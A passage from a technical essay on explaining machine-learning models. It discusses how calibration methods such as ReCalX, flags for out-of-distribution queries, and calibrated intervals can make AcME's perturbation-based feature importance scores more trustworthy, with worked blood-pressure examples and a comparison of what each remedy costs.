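A less drastic remedy corrects the model's confidence without changing its weights. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 80% of the transactions it gives an 80% chance of fraud should be fraudulent. A model that is well calibrated on real rows can still be badly calibrated on altered ones.

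Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, work out how this affects explanations. They keep a set of features $S$, replace the others, and measure how much better the model predicts than when all its features are replaced. The measure of error is log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the right class a low probability. They prove that the improvement is

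$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the prediction with every feature replaced is from the overall class frequencies. It is the same for every set $S$, so it can't affect a ranking. The second is the information that the model's predictions from $S$ carry about the class, and the third is the calibration error of those predictions. If the predictions from weight alone carry 0.20 units of information but have a calibration error of 0.15, weight appears to contribute only 0.05. A feature can look unimportant because the model is overconfident when few other features are available.

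This result is about global importance. For the explanation of a single case, Decker and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the distortion. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the mean squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of replaced features. This limit is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence the second term alone is 4.9, while Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The case for calibrating local explanations has to rest on experiments.

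Their remedy, ReCalX, works as follows:

1. Choose how to replace features, for example with their means.
2. Divide the possible shares of replaced features into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. For each bin, take some labelled rows that the model didn't train on and replace random sets of features of the right size.
4. Find the number $T$, called a temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on those altered rows when one divides the model's raw class scores by it.
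5. When explaining a case, look up the share of features replaced in each query and divide the scores by that bin's temperature.

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. If a two-class model has raw scores of 2 and 0, it gives the first class a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

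Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on tables and images. On four tabular data sets, it cut the largest calibration error by 75% to 92% for a simple neural network and by 7% to 92% for a more elaborate one. Ordinary calibration, which uses a single temperature fitted to unaltered rows, increased the largest error in seven of these eight tests.

They also removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model to check whether the rankings had improved. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. The other tabular data sets gave similar results. This is encouraging, but the check measures how useful features are for prediction, and the original model may rely on different ones.

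Image attributions became less sensitive to tiny input changes. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), found that they also agreed better with the regions people consider important. For one image model, the rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

### Whether calibration would help AcME

Global AcME's queries resemble those in these tests, because each sets every feature except one to its mean, as Decker and colleagues do when they keep a single feature. Across ten tabular data sets, they found that calibration error tended to grow with the share of features replaced. When global AcME explains a classifier, it therefore replaces close to the share of features at which this error was usually worst.

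ReCalX would still do little about quantile queries that fall outside the training data, because its temperature depends on how many features a query replaces, not on how far it moves them. The global queries all replace the same number of features, so they all get the same temperature, and the same is true of the local queries. A query that sets the tall man's weight to 55 kg would get the same correction as one that sets it to 83 kg.

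Calibration applies even less directly to regression, because a model that predicts blood pressure as a single number has no confidence to calibrate. Decker and colleagues extend their theory to models that predict a distribution, and they report lower calibration errors on two tabular regression data sets. One correction they suggest for regression multiplies the predictions by a constant and adds another. If every query and the baseline got the same correction, all of AcME's scores would scale by the same factor and their ranking would not change.

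### Marking the unsupported queries

Flagging leaves the model's predictions unchanged and marks the ones the user should distrust. In their ICE plots, Hooker and Mentch draw each curve solid where the feature's value lies within two standard deviations of the value predicted from the case's other features, and broken elsewhere. They could calculate this range exactly because they had simulated the data, but with real data the user has to estimate it.

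They warn against averaging only the solid stretches. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, and the two features rise together. Every ICE curve for $x_1$ is flat, but at high values of $x_1$ only the cases with high $x_2$ have solid stretches. The average of the solid stretches therefore rises with $x_1$, as if the model used $x_1$. A single AcME plot avoids this problem because all of its queries start from the same baseline.

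Several methods could identify which AcME dots to mark. Burger's check on LIME compared each altered row's distance to its nearest real neighbours with the distances typical of real rows. A density model could instead estimate how common each combination of values is. With many features, both methods can fail to flag a query that breaks a correlation, as in the earlier 20-feature example.

A conditional range doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the moved feature only with what the other features predict. But it won't flag a baseline that falls between clusters, like the factory machine's average of medium temperature and speed. Distance to the nearest real rows would flag that baseline, at least in a table with few features, so it makes sense to use both checks.

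Here is a made-up local AcME plot for a 44-year-old man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 88 kg. The model predicts a blood pressure of 124 for him. AcME uses five quantiles from the trimmed range, and age is unrelated to his build.

| Quantile level | Weight (kg) | Prediction | Within 2 standard deviations? | Age | Prediction | Within 2 standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 106 | no | 24 | 118 | yes |
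| 0.3 | 64 | 121 | yes | 34 | 121 | yes |
| 0.5 | 72 | 122 | yes | 44 | 124 | yes |
| 0.7 | 81 | 123 | yes | 54 | 127 | yes |
| 0.9 | 96 | 125 | yes | 68 | 130 | yes |
| **AcME score, all queries** | | **13.9** | | | **10.2** | |
| **AcME score, supported queries** | | **4.7** | | | **10.2** | |

With all the queries included, weight ranks above age. Most of weight's score comes from the drop to 106 at 55 kg, a weight 2.3 standard deviations below that expected at his height. Without that query, weight scores less than half as much as age.

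The ranking depends on the threshold. With a limit of 2.5 standard deviations instead of 2, the dot at 55 kg would stay and weight would rank first again. Down-weighting doubtful queries would avoid the sharp cut-off. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that weights altered inputs by how close they are to real ones. The user would still have to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance.

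Leaving queries out also lowers sound scores. In a linear model, if global AcME scores used only queries within two conditional standard deviations, the score for a feature with a correlation of 0.9 with another feature would fall to less than half that of an equally strong independent feature. Conditional sampling causes the same shrinkage, which does not depend on how the model extrapolates. It would be safer to keep the doubtful queries on the plot as hollow circles and report the scores with and without them. If the two scores differ a lot, the user can look at the queries responsible.

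### Intervals around attributions

Some methods attach an uncertainty interval to each attribution. If queries far from the data got wide intervals, a separate flag would be unnecessary.

*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) builds on a slower method, Calibrated Explanations, which alters the case one feature at a time and compares the calibrated predictions before and after. The fast version alters a set of labelled calibration rows in advance, by shuffling one feature or adding noise to it, and fits a separate calibrator for each feature. To explain a case, it runs the model's prediction through the ordinary calibrator and each feature's own calibrator. The difference between the two results is the feature's weight, and the calibrators also supply its interval. On 25 classification data sets, an explanation averaged 0.002 seconds, compared with 0.22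 seconds for the slower method.

For ordinary regression, the intervals don't widen away from the data. The calibrator collects the model's errors on the calibration rows and adds them to each new prediction $h(\mathbf{x})$:

$$C_{(i)} = h(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the $i$th smallest error. Suppose that 90% of the errors fall between −12 and 14. A prediction of 124 for the tall man as he is gets an interval from 112 to 138, and the prediction of 106 at 55 kg gets one from 94 to 120. Both are 26 wide. The fast version has another problem here, which Löfström and colleagues point out. The relative sizes of its feature weights are the same for every case, so they recommend it only for classification and for the probability that an outcome exceeds a threshold.

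For classification, the width of the interval does vary, but it depends on a case's features only through the model's score. The calibrator uses that score to estimate the probability twice, once as if the case belonged to the class and once as if it didn't, and the interval is the gap between the two estimates. It tends to be wide when few calibration rows have a similar score, whatever their features. An impossible combination of features can therefore have a narrow interval if it gets a common score.

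The guarantees behind these intervals also assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration rows, but quantile queries don't. Löfström and colleagues leave the problem of altered inputs outside the data's natural range to future work.

*ConformaDecompose* (2026) addresses part of this for regression. Its motivation is that using one calibration threshold for all cases hides why a particular interval is wide. The method gradually narrows the calibration data to rows around the case and tracks how the interval shrinks and settles. Applied to quantile queries, this could make the interval's width depend on where a query falls. In an empty region of the feature space, though, there would be no nearby rows to calibrate on, and the lack of neighbours would be a more direct warning than the interval.

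Disagreement among refitted neural networks is a better signal of a doubtful query. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, this disagreement was greater away from the training data. But measuring it requires training several networks, and it may miss a bias that a random forest repeats each time it is refitted.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What the analyst needs | Extra computation | Main choice |
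|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | training data with outcomes, and the learning method | at least one new model per feature | drop, shuffle or redraw |
| Training on altered inputs | the same, before the model goes into use | one training run on twice the rows | how to alter the rows |
| ReCalX | predicted probabilities and a few hundred labelled rows | about 20,000 predictions with 200 rows, ten bins and ten alterations per bin | replacement values and bins |
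| Fast Calibrated Explanations | predictions and labelled calibration rows | one calibrator per feature | type and amount of noise |
| Neighbour distance | training rows | a search for each query | scaling of features, threshold |
| Density | training rows | a model of the joint distribution | type of model, threshold |
| Conditional range | training rows | one regression per feature | width of the range |

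AcME's main attraction is speed, and a conditional range preserves most of it. For Boston Housing, an analyst would fit 13 regressions once and reuse them for every later explanation, without retraining the original model or needing house prices. Fitting the regressions, however, requires access to the training rows. AcME itself can run on quantiles and means supplied by someone else, but these don't show how the features depend on one another, so a user who has only those summaries can't tell which dots to mark.
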